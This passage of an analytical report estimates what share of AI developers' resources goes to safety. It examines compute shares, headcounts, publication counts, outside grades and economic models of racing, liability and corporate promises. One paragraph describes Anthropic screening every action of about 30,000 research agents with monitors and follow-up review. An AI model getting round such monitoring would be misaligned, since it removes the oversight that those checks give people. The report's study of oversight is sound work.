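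- a net loss of more than $80 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72 billion was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used roughly $5.9 billion of compute for purposes other than serving customers. If the 6% figure from July applies, roughly $350 million of that went to safety.

| Total | Safety compute as a share of it |
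|---|---|
| Compute not used to serve customers | 6% |
| All compute | about 4% |
| Revenue | about 2% |

Anthropic's revenue for the half-year can't have been much above $18 billion, because the company took in about $35 billion in the year to September, $16.8 billion of it in the last three months.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The July week was typical of the six months before it. Safety's share may have been higher or lower in the spring.
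- All of the $5.9 billion went on AI research and development. If some of the chips were idle, or staff used them for other work, the true sum is smaller. If only half of the money went on research, safety compute cost about $180 million.
- An hour of safety compute cost as much as any other hour. Safety researchers may use older and cheaper chips.

The $350 million also leaves out safety researchers' pay, grants to outside researchers and the running cost of misuse classifiers, so it isn't an estimate of Anthropic's whole safety budget.

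Even a company's total compute is open to dispute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Counting that compute toward the developers' totals would make their safety shares smaller. Google DeepMind's total is also uncertain, because some of its compute may support the rest of Google's business. A 6% safety share could therefore represent quite different levels of effort at different companies.

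Anthropic doesn't seem to be short of money for safety. Its $350 million of safety compute would be about 0.3% of the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June. Chips may be harder to get than cash, but much safety work, such as hiring researchers or paying outside testers, needs few chips.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected with OpenAI, committed to investing at least $1 billion over the following 12 months, according to the company's answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The $1 billion is the first part of a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", a field that includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. OpenAI did not say how much each field would get. The foundation's grants are separate from what the company spends on its own models, so they can't be counted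 toward the share of OpenAI's research budget that goes to safety.

OpenAI also told the institute about a $2 million grant programme for independent research on AI and mental health, which drew more than 1,000 applications. An equal split would have given each applicant less than $2,000. Some proposals were no doubt weak, but OpenAI could probably have found good uses for more money, at least in this field.

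### Staff

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked four developers for staff numbers in early 2026, and they declined to give any. Olson's column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), instead used an estimate from Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm. According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai estimated that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full time on safety, or about 3.4%. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

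Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. This method can undercount them because it misses people who don't describe their work online or who describe it vaguely. It can also overcount them because Glass.ai deliberately searched broadly. It considered people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which are rewards for finding flaws. Many bug bounty participants are not employees.

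OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, though none offered a better number. They may well be right. But safety staff would have to number 550 to make up 5% of 11,000 people, so Glass.ai would have to have missed about a third of them. For the share to reach 10%, it would have to have missed about two thirds.

The percentage also depends on which employees are counted. The 11,000 include people in sales, law and finance, who wouldn't work on AI safety at any company. If half of the employees did research or engineering, the same 373 people would be nearly 7% of that half. Dividing Anthropic's 119 by the 5,300 employees in its prospectus would be a worse mistake, because the 119 dates from about March and the 5,300 from September, and the company was growing fast.

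Olson notes that roughly a dozen people, from a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the work on DeepMind's protein-folding system, which won a Nobel Prize. Olson's point is that companies get a lot of good publicity from small teams. The example also weakens the case for judging a company's safety work by how many people do it, since a small team can achieve a great deal.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the workweeks researchers recorded for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, but it does not give their share of total staff time. The absolute increase was the largest of any major research area at the company. Some of it came from new hires and some from researchers who moved from other work. Growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident in July.

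Safety's share of research rises only if safety work grows faster than research as a whole. Suppose safety took 5% of research time in January, and the time spent on it grew by 77% by September. Its share would rise to 6.8% if total research time grew by 30%, but would stay at 5% if the total also grew by 77%. OpenAI's figure does show that the company can move people to safety work quickly after an accident, which an annual headcount would not reveal.

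Staff time is becoming a poorer measure of effort because AI agents do a growing share of the research. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Counting people would rank a safety team of twenty with few agents above a team of ten with many, even though the smaller team may get more done.

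### Publications

Another way to estimate safety's share of research is to count what the companies publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The collection starts in 2016 for OpenAI, 2021 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepMind, and runs to the end of 2025.

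Finke used a Google language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety work if its probability of safety rounded to one. Finke then fitted a curve to each company's results to show how the share of safety work had changed over time.

Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind, but falling at Anthropic, a decline Finke calls "very robust". Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety-minded company comes mostly from its work up to about 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

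That conclusion is too strong for the method. Finke's data came from Anthropic's main research page, but the company posts much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog. A reader pointed this out under a second posting of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, and Finke agreed that a new version should include the blog. If Anthropic moved its technical safety work to the alignment blog and used the main page for product news, the measured safety share would fall even if the research stayed the same. Finke also acknowledges that the people who build products such as Claude Code may have started to publish more.

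The rounding also loses information. Ten publications that each have a 40% chance of being about safety count as none, although the best guess is that four of them are. Every publication has equal weight, whether it took one person a week or fifty people a year.

The most serious problem is that companies choose what to publish. Another reader argued that frontier developers rarely share research that would help competitors improve their best models, but are often willing to publish safety work. If a company had 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and published all of its safety projects but only a tenth of its capabilities projects, safety would make up 53% of its publications but 10% of its research. DeepMind's safety share is skewed in the other direction because it publishes a lot of work on science, which lowers the share but isn't evidence of how it develops its language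 models.

Finke described the result as an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful connection to what matters, which seems fair. The count is useful for learning what these companies tell the public about their research, but it can't be used to calculate what share of their effort goes to safety.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practices twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, and seven independent experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged the grades.

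| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Preparation for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

None of the 37 indicators measures how much a company spends on safety. The closest ones cover whether it publishes research on extreme risks and whether it supports outside researchers with money, mentoring or access to its models. Others depend on decisions that cost little, such as publishing the company's whistleblower policy. A company could therefore spend a lot on safety and still get a poor grade because it is secretive or has no clear rules about when to stop.

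The grades give some information about allocation among the lowest-graded developers. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. This is consistent with xAI devoting a near-zero share of its spending to safety, but a lack of public evidence doesn't prove it.

How much companies disclose affects the whole ranking. The institute sent every company a survey, and the five that answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) got the five highest scores. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. But answering also gave them a chance to supply favourable evidence, and taking part in the survey is one of the indicators. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official company documents are truthful.

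The grades are best treated as expert judgements of how well each company handles risk. Anthropic's first place is a reason to suspect that it devotes a larger share of its spending to safety than most other developers do, but it doesn't prove this, because the experts had no spending figures to compare.

### Work that is hard to classify

Much of the disagreement about what share of resources goes to safety comes from work that serves both safety and capabilities. If compute serves both equally, Anthropic counts it as capability work. Dean and Larsen would go further and classify anything that improves capabilities at all as capability work. A company that wanted to report a high safety share could instead count everything that substantially benefits safety.

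The choice can matter more than any plausible change in the budget. Imagine that a company divides 100 units of research compute like this:

- 3 units for work that only makes models safer;
- 3 for work that mainly makes them safer but also a little more capable;
- 10 for work that does both equally;
- 84 for everything else.

Under Dean and Larsen's rule the safety share is 3%, under Anthropic's it is 6%, and under the generous rule it is 16%.

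Strict rules make sense for limiting capabilities research, but they are less suited to measuring a company's safety effort. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. Much safety research is like this, such as interviewing experts on biological weapons or drafting rules for how a model should behave. Olson reports that one person was the main author of the 84-page document on how Claude should behave, which would have taken hardly any compute to write.

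Evaluations can also serve both safety and capabilities work. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or conduct AI research shows the developer how dangerous the model is, but also how capable it is and where it needs improvement. Anthropic counts evaluations as safety work when safety is their main purpose, but a research team may want the results both to assess danger and to improve the model.

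Developers run classifiers on customers' conversations to block requests for help with weapons or other crimes. Training these classifiers is research, but running them is part of serving customers, so safety's share of research compute, such as Anthropic's 6%, doesn't include it. A company could double its spending on running classifiers without changing its published safety share.

Security can prevent great harm, because a thief who steals a dangerous model can remove its safeguards. It also protects the company's most valuable property, so even a company that didn't care about the public would pay for it. Glass.ai's headcount included people who keep AI tools secure. The Future of Life Institute didn't try to assess how much companies spend on protecting their models, because companies rarely disclose it.

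The two purposes are even harder to separate when a company monitors its own AI agents. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, and it screened every action before an agent could carry it out. Out of more than a billion decisions that month, its monitors blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in all. A second system reviews records afterwards and marks one or two in every thousand for further analysis. These checks reduce the risk of losing control of the agents. They also let Anthropic use far more agents than it could safely leave unsupervised, so better monitoring can speed up the development of its next model.

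### The companies' case that shares understate their effort

Anthropic told Olson that it builds safety into all its key teams and that the count of 119 people "materially understates" how many employees work on reducing risks from advanced AI. This is plausible because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may belong to a general training team, and their work might not be recorded as safety in job titles or compute logs.

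But the argument is hard to test because the companies that make it have not said how many people they would count. Safety work spread across a company is also easier to cut unnoticed, since no team disappears when an engineer stops spending a day a week on it. Developers could address this by asking staff to estimate how they divide their time and publishing the results, as OpenAI has partly done with its figure for workweeks.

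Safety can also cost a company potential revenue, which does not appear in any budget. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to a critic with a list of costly choices, including delaying the release of Mythos, filtering biology requests very strictly, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Anthropic also forfeited a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. Olson puts the value of the company's Pentagon contracts at up to $200 million. If the whole amount was at stake, the refusal cost more than half as much as the estimated $350 million of safety compute for the first half of 2026.

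Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on Amodei's list came at substantial cost, but thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons. A delay can give a company time to fix ordinary faults, and strict filters reduce the risk of lawsuits. Even so, the cost of delay could easily be larger than any research budget in the industry. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, about $180 million a day. If holding back a model for a month reduced revenue by only 10%, it would cost around $550 million.

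The share of a company's budget that goes to safety doesn't show whether the company holds back dangerous models. A company that spends little on safety but holds back dangerous models could be safer than one that spends a lot and releases everything. If a company spends a small share on safety and also releases dangerous models, that is strong evidence that safety has little influence on its decisions.

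### Comparing developers with the public's "more than 5%"

Anthropic's 6% can't be compared directly with the public's wish for more than 5%, because the 6% is a share of research compute in one week, while Just Capital asked about total AI investment excluding infrastructure.

The right comparison depends on whether rented chips count as infrastructure, which Just Capital's total excludes. If they do, the total leaves out nearly all compute and consists mostly of pay. The closest published measure is then headcount. Safety staff made up 3.4% of employees across four developers, though the count probably missed some of them. If rented chips don't count as infrastructure, the total includes the compute that serves customers, and Anthropic's safety compute is about 4% of its compute spending, before counting salaries.

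Just Capital's broad definition of safety, however, would include content filters, much security work and the monitoring of agents, all of which a share of research compute may leave out. Counting them could put Anthropic well above 5%. So the published figures don't show whether the best-graded developer spends what most of the public wants, and they contain even less information about the others.

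Anthropic's 6% of research compute is far below two more demanding targets. Bengio, Hinton and others proposed in 2024 that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety, and OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety research but later abandoned the promise. Even if Anthropic's cautious rule for mixed work halved its measured share, the true share would be 12%, still far below both targets.

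## Economic models of how much to spend and why firms spend less

US agencies decide how much road and air safety is worth by putting a dollar value on the lives saved, and the same method can justify large sums for AI safety. The amount it justifies depends mainly on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured. Economic models predict that AI companies will spend less than society would want, even if their leaders agree about the danger. A company pays for all of its safety work but suffers only part of the harm from an accident, and a careful company may lose the market to a faster rival.

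### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would pay $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. US agencies use a value of about $10 million when they assess safety policies.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied this value to AI. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year. If the danger lies within the next two decades, removing it would be worth about 5% of national income every year over that period. For comparison, the US gave up about 4% of a year's income in lost economic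 activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

These sums assume that money can remove the whole risk. Jones's full model assumes that it can remove only part, and that each further dollar removes less than the one before:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

- δ(x) is the chance of extinction if each person spends x on reducing it.
- δ₀ is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything.
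- φ is the fraction of that risk that money could remove.
- N is the number of people, so Nx is total spending.
- α measures how quickly spending works.

People should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would if they consumed it:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

Here u′(c) is the benefit of consuming slightly more today, −δ′(x) is the fall in risk from spending slightly more, V is the value of future life for those who survive, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future.

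In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and arrives in ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's national income would remove half of that half, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones values the rest of an average American's life, seen from today, at about 120 years of consumption. With these inputs, the best share of income to spend, s, solves

e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × (1 − s)²

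The 6.93 combines the ten years with the effectiveness of spending. The last term reflects that people mind cuts in consumption more as they get poorer. Both sides equal about 3 when s is 15.8%. Spending that share of national income every year for a decade would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

When Jones changed one input at a time, the answer ranged from 5.9%, when money could remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, when people also cared about one future generation as large as today's population. Jones then ran 10 million simulations for each of three cases, drawing the inputs at random.

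| Case | Average best share of national income | Simulations in which the best share was zero | Simulations in which it was at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk between 0 and 2%, people alive today only | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| The same risk, with some concern for future people | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk between 0 and 10%, people alive today only | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The simulations in which the best share was zero combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it.

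### Why the baseline figure is too high

By Jones's own values, spending the 15.8% costs more than it is worth. The spending comes to about $134,000 per person over the decade and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000. Even eliminating the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000.

The cause seems to be that the model counts income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years. It values a life at 122 years of consumption, which is 12.2 ten-year periods. With 12.2 in the equation instead of 122, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. The simulations use the same equation, so the shares in the table are probably too high as well.

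This doesn't mean that zero is the right answer. If the initial risk is 5%, which was the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the corrected equation gives about 8% of national income a year. (The researchers' estimate was not for the next ten years alone, so the true input could be lower.)

The assumption about effectiveness matters just as much. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, or a third of 1% of US national income. That is about $290 for each American. At $10 million a life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.003 percentage points, or 1 chance in 34,000. On the baseline assumptions, the first $100 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.001 percentage points.

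The baseline may well be too pessimistic about early spending. Its risk function makes the first $100 billion only slightly more productive per dollar than the first $10 trillion. In a field as small as AI safety, the best unfunded projects could be much better than the average project in a budget of trillions. But there may be too few trained researchers to use $100 billion well. Arguing for or against a large safety budget on economic grounds therefore requires an estimate of what the next dollar would achieve, which can't be worked out from the value of a life.

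### Asteroid defence

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a reply printed with Jones's chapter, looked at what the US spends on another threat to everyone, asteroid strikes. NASA began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015 and changed the path of a harmless one in 2022. Chevalier puts the cost at $3 billion, a generous estimate, and guesses that the work halved the chance of a devastating strike on the US from about 2.4 in a million per year. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 12 in a million, or about 4,080 fewer expected deaths among 340 million people, at roughly $0.75 million per death avoided. Jones's method would justify spending ten times as much, or $7.5 million per life, after allowing for the ten years that people will have aged.

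The $0.75 million figure is probably somewhat too low, because the calculation treats asteroids big enough to destroy a city as if they would kill everyone in the country. Leaving out these smaller asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million, still far below $7.5 million.

The public doesn't seem to object to asteroid defence. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which only 9% of adults thought NASA should not do it and 60% gave it top priority. So either the calculation is wrong, the survey answers are shallow, or the government doesn't respond to what people want.

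Low spending makes the calculation a poor forecast of what governments will do, but it could still be right as advice, since governments may be spending too little. Chevalier also suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, in which case adding up the value of each life overstates what they would pay.

The survey answers about asteroid defence don't necessarily conflict with the US budget for it, which is about $300 million a year, or less than a dollar per person. Jones's method would justify about $9 per person. Someone who calls asteroid defence a top priority could be content with either amount, and probably doesn't know which one the country spends. The AI polls have the same weakness, because nearly all of their questions are about aims rather than amounts of spending.

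There is some evidence that the government was slow to respond. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but it provided little money at first. If few voters choose a candidate based on asteroid policy, a member of Congress loses few votes by endorsing a popular aim without funding it.

Free-riding explains part of the pattern. A country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone, and hardly any countries outside the US and Europe pay. But Chevalier's calculation counts only American lives, so if $7.5 million is the right value, the US spends too little even to protect its own people.

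The best explanation seems to be a combination of shallow answers and weak political pressure. Work on AI risk may receive less support than work on asteroids because astronomers can calculate the chance of a strike, whereas the chance of an AI catastrophe is a matter of judgement. Chevalier notes that the President and Congress maintained asteroid spending in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk. AI companies also profit from moving quickly, and they make most of the decisions about AI safety.

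### What a company gains by preventing harm

Much of the benefit of safety work is an externality, so a company that weighs only its own costs and benefits will stop spending too early. Suppose an AI company could carry out five safety projects at $100 million each. It would bear 5% of the harm from an accident, through compensation, lost customers and damage to its own property, and other people would bear the rest.

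| Project | Expected harm avoided | The company's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| First | $5 billion | $250 million |
| Second | $3 billion | $150 million |
| Third | $1.2 billion | $60 million |
| Fourth | $400 million | $20 million |
| Fifth | $50 million | $2.5 million |

The first four projects are each worth more to society than the $100 million they cost, but only the first two are worth more than that to the company. It therefore spends $200 million, although $400 million would be best for society. It would also do the third project if it bore 10% of the harm, and the fourth if it bore more than 25%.

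The company in this example bears a twentieth of the harm but spends half of the ideal amount. The size of the shortfall depends on how much less useful each project is than the one before it. If the third and fourth projects were nearly as useful as the second, the company would do them too.

Courts can hold a company liable so that it pays for more of the harm it causes. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe no one would be left to bring a lawsuit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

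Making a company pay for all the harm could also make it too cautious about releasing products, since it doesn't receive all the benefits either. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, worked out the balance for a single company deciding when to release a possibly unsafe AI system. Its incentives match society's when

harm to others ÷ the company's liability = benefit to customers ÷ the company's profit

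If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the company should pay for a quarter of the harm, because it gets a quarter of the combined gains. A company that pays for only 5% of the harm would release too early, and one that pays for all of it would wait too long.

### Racing against other companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has the model that deals most directly with the choice between speed and safety. In it, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every company regardless of which one caused it.

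The main result is that splitting the industry's resources among more companies makes the race faster and more dangerous. Each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety, so AGI is more likely to cause doom if one of them builds it. A company that slows down in a crowded race is more likely to lose the race, while its caution still protects all its rivals.

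When the number of companies passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though reaching AGI brings the winner an expected loss. Suppose the winner gains 100 if all goes well, doom costs every company 300, and the chance of doom is 40%. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300, or −60. A company that drops out gives up its chance at the gain of 100 and still faces an expected loss of 120 if another company builds AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that companies may as well take part and hope to win.

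Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of doom when there are few companies, because they can afford more safety work while racing, but raises the risk when there are many. Limiting access to chips could therefore raise the risk in an industry with two or three leading developers and lower it in one with ten.

In this model, competition can be useful when one competitor is cautious. If a company convinces its rivals that it will move slowly and invest in safety, they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious government project could have a similar effect. But the rivals have to believe the company, because each competitor would gain if the others slowed down and it did not.

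*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reached a different result about the number of companies. In its model, two rivals are usually the worst case, and adding more makes each less reckless. Competitors choose how much to restrain their technology, and the least restrained one determines the risk for everybody. The benefit of being slightly more reckless than the others is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of competitors. This is 0.25 for two, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The benefit shrinks because a small advantage is unlikely to decide who wins in a large field.

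Both models predict more danger with two companies than with one, but they disagree about the effect of adding more companies. The 2026 model assumes that companies share a fixed pool of resources, so a company that spends more on safety has less to spend on speed. The 2025 model has no such pool, and restraint costs no money. AI safety uses scarce chips and researchers, so the 2026 model is more realistic in that respect, but a new developer may bring new investment instead of dividing a fixed pool.

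The models so far show that developers spend less on safety than they should, but not how much less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers. In the model, they use half of their computing power for capabilities research and 5% for safety. They get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, the same progress would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

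In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% without slowing the race lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%. This is partly because Gan assumes that half of what developers learn about safety needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half rises with the square root of the safety share. A fivefold increase in the share therefore speeds up learning by only about 62%. If these assumptions are roughly right, a public that asks for a larger safety share would get less protection from it than from a slower race.

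Gan also separated two reasons why developers race. They ignore the danger they pose to each other, and each wants to win the prize. Averaged over the two orders in which these reasons can be removed from the model, the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and for 44% when it is 25%. These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the developers would choose the assumed speed. The model therefore isn't evidence that competition is that strong.

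### When companies might restrain themselves

The most extreme risks may give companies a selfish reason to be careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit and would lose all of it in a disaster. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Both companies race if the danger is low, but if it is high, they keep pace with safety research without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

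Companies find it harder to hold back when they can hide their latest models for a time, because one company could then build a large lead before its rival reacted. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model by the same economists, companies that see each other's decisions immediately never go beyond a certain level of danger, but they may race until disaster strikes if news of a rival stopping arrives too slowly. Publishing how a company uses its computing power could therefore make it safer for rivals to slow down, as well as informing the public.

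Customers, liability and reputation all give companies reasons to reduce ordinary risks. A hospital won't keep paying for AI that leaks its records, and users in the earlier experiment on AI assistants were willing to pay several dollars a month for privacy. A company may also lose talented staff after a scandal. These incentives are strongest when the customer suffers the harm and can tell which product is safer.

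Companies have much weaker incentives to prevent a catastrophe than to improve accuracy or data security. Customers can't easily check whether a developer has reduced the chance of losing control of its next model. An accident at a careless company may also hurt a careful company's reputation if the public blames the whole industry. We should therefore expect companies to spend close to the right amount on accuracy and data security, and much too little on preventing disasters that would mostly harm outsiders. A large total safety budget could hide this imbalance.

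First-mover advantages also weaken the effect of liability. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two companies may both release early because each fears losing customers to the other, even when liability would make a single company wait. But when testing before release reveals little, competition can instead produce too few early releases, because a company may hold back and let its rival discover whether the technology is safe.

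### What data could test the models

Most of these models predict that companies will spend less on safety, or move faster, than they would if they counted everybody's losses. None of them predicts a specific safety share for a real company, so Anthropic's 6% of research compute neither confirms nor contradicts them. Several kinds of data would help:

- **Safety shares over time.** If developers published them regularly, researchers could see whether they fall when a new rival appears or an existing one catches up.
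- **Changes in liability.** If a state made developers pay for more of the harm they cause, the models predict higher spending on the risks that the law covers and little change in the rest.
- **Spending by type of risk.** A breakdown would show whether companies neglect harm to outsiders more than harm to customers.
- **Estimates of what extra money would achieve.** Safety researchers could say what they would do with twice the budget and how much risk it would remove, which is the input that Jones's calculation most needs.

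An experiment could also test the disagreement about the number of rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han had people race in pairs, so their results can't distinguish the two predictions. Running the same game with two, three and five players would show whether people become more or less reckless as rivals are added.

It is harder to tell the externality apart from simple disagreement about the danger. Executives who think the risk is tiny would spend little on safety even if they had to bear all the harm. Their views on common rules can help distinguish the two explanations. A company that sees little danger should oppose limits on everybody, while one that fears its rivals should welcome them. In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers supported slowing down together, which fits a fear of rivals. But critics have warned that government intervention could protect established companies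 from new competitors, so a company could also support a common rule to make money.

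## Whether companies' plans and promises predict their spending

Companies' plans for capital spending, on things like buildings and equipment, predict their actual spending well, but their public statements of values predict their behavior much less well. Most promises about AI safety are closer to statements of values because they don't name an amount. The best-known exception is OpenAI's 2023 promise to use 20% of its compute for research on controlling superintelligence. The team meant to use this compute got far less than promised before OpenAI disbanded it.

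### Investment plans and later spending

*Investment Plans and Stock Returns* (Lamont, 2000) used US government survey data from 1948 to 1993 on how much firms planned to invest in the coming year. These plans explained more than three-quarters of the year-to-year variation in the growth of total US business investment.

A more recent survey, by Duke University, asks chief financial officers every quarter what percentage change they expect in their company's capital spending over the next 12 months. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2015) found a correlation of 0.78 between planned and actual investment growth for US companies as a whole, which means the plans account for about 61% (0.78 squared) of the variation in actual growth.

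Companies' plans predict total national spending better than they predict a single company's spending, because one firm's overspending cancels out another's underspending. Charoenwong, Kimura and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Budgeting, Uncertainty, and Misallocation*, followed about 6,000 Japanese firms a year from 2005 to 2016. A model based mainly on each firm's expected productivity explained only 8% of the variation in investment. Adding the firm's own investment plan raised this to 47%. The rest remained unexplained, even though firms gave their plans about six weeks into the year they covered.

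Companies may stick to their plans partly because changing them is expensive. In the Japanese data, firms that strayed further from their plans, in either direction, had lower profit margins the following year. Charoenwong and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of deviation cost an average firm about $2 million in profit. They accounted for surprises in productivity, but other bad news could have caused both the change of plan and the lower profit.

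Companies still depart from their plans when conditions change. In a survey published by the Richmond Fed (2025), more than four in ten financial executives said they had postponed, reduced or cancelled investment plans in the first half of 2025 because of concerns about trade. Finance chiefs also tend to be too optimistic after a good year. Gennaioli and colleagues found that when profits had been unusually high, earnings growth slowed about four times as much as finance chiefs expected. An AI company that sets its safety budget during a boom may therefore overestimate the revenue it will have to fund it.

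Plans for safety spending are probably less reliable than plans for capital spending. A company usually builds a factory or buys machines because it expects to profit from them, so it has a strong reason to carry out the plan. It has less reason to carry out a plan for safety work that mostly protects outsiders. Capital spending also appears in a company's accounts, where anyone can compare it with the plan, but safety spending usually doesn't appear there.

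### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a group that represents many of the largest US companies. They committed to delivering value to everyone with a stake in their companies, including workers and communities, not just shareholders.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 of the companies that signed with 3,961 that did not. They weighted the non-signers to resemble the signers in size, profitability, growth and other respects. They looked at which companies the authorities penalised for breaking federal laws in 2018, the year before the statement, and in 2020, the year after.

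Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than other companies to have at least one violation in a year. About 54% of the weighted sample had one, so the rates were roughly 65% for signatories and 44% for the others. The gap was 14.3 points for labour-law violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones. Signing made no detectable difference to any of these gaps. The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year, but the results were similar when Raghunandan and Rajgopal added data from 2017 and 2021.

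According to ProMarket (2022), another study examined the companies' own documents and found that, two years after the statement, the companies had generally kept the rules and practices that put shareholders first.

Some of the evidence is positive. *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to stop doing business in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Signatories also had higher ratings for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment, and some of these ratings improved after 2019.

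Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that rating agencies scored the signatories above their peers. These ratings are weaker evidence than the violations, because the two researchers had earlier shown that such ratings depend on how much a company discloses, not on how often it breaks the law. The Russian result is harder to dismiss because leaving a country costs a company money, but the effect was small.

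A budget has several advantages as a forecast over a statement of values. It specifies an amount and a period, and it comes from people with the authority to spend the money. By the time people are surveyed about it, the company may already have placed orders and hired staff. A promise to "deliver value" to everyone is compatible with almost any budget. Hardly any of the chief executives who signed the Roundtable statement had asked their boards for approval, which suggests they didn't expect it to change how their companies were run.

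The comparison is imperfect because the budget studies measure spending, while the Roundtable studies mostly measure conduct. Signatories may have spent more on their workers in ways that didn't reduce violations.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

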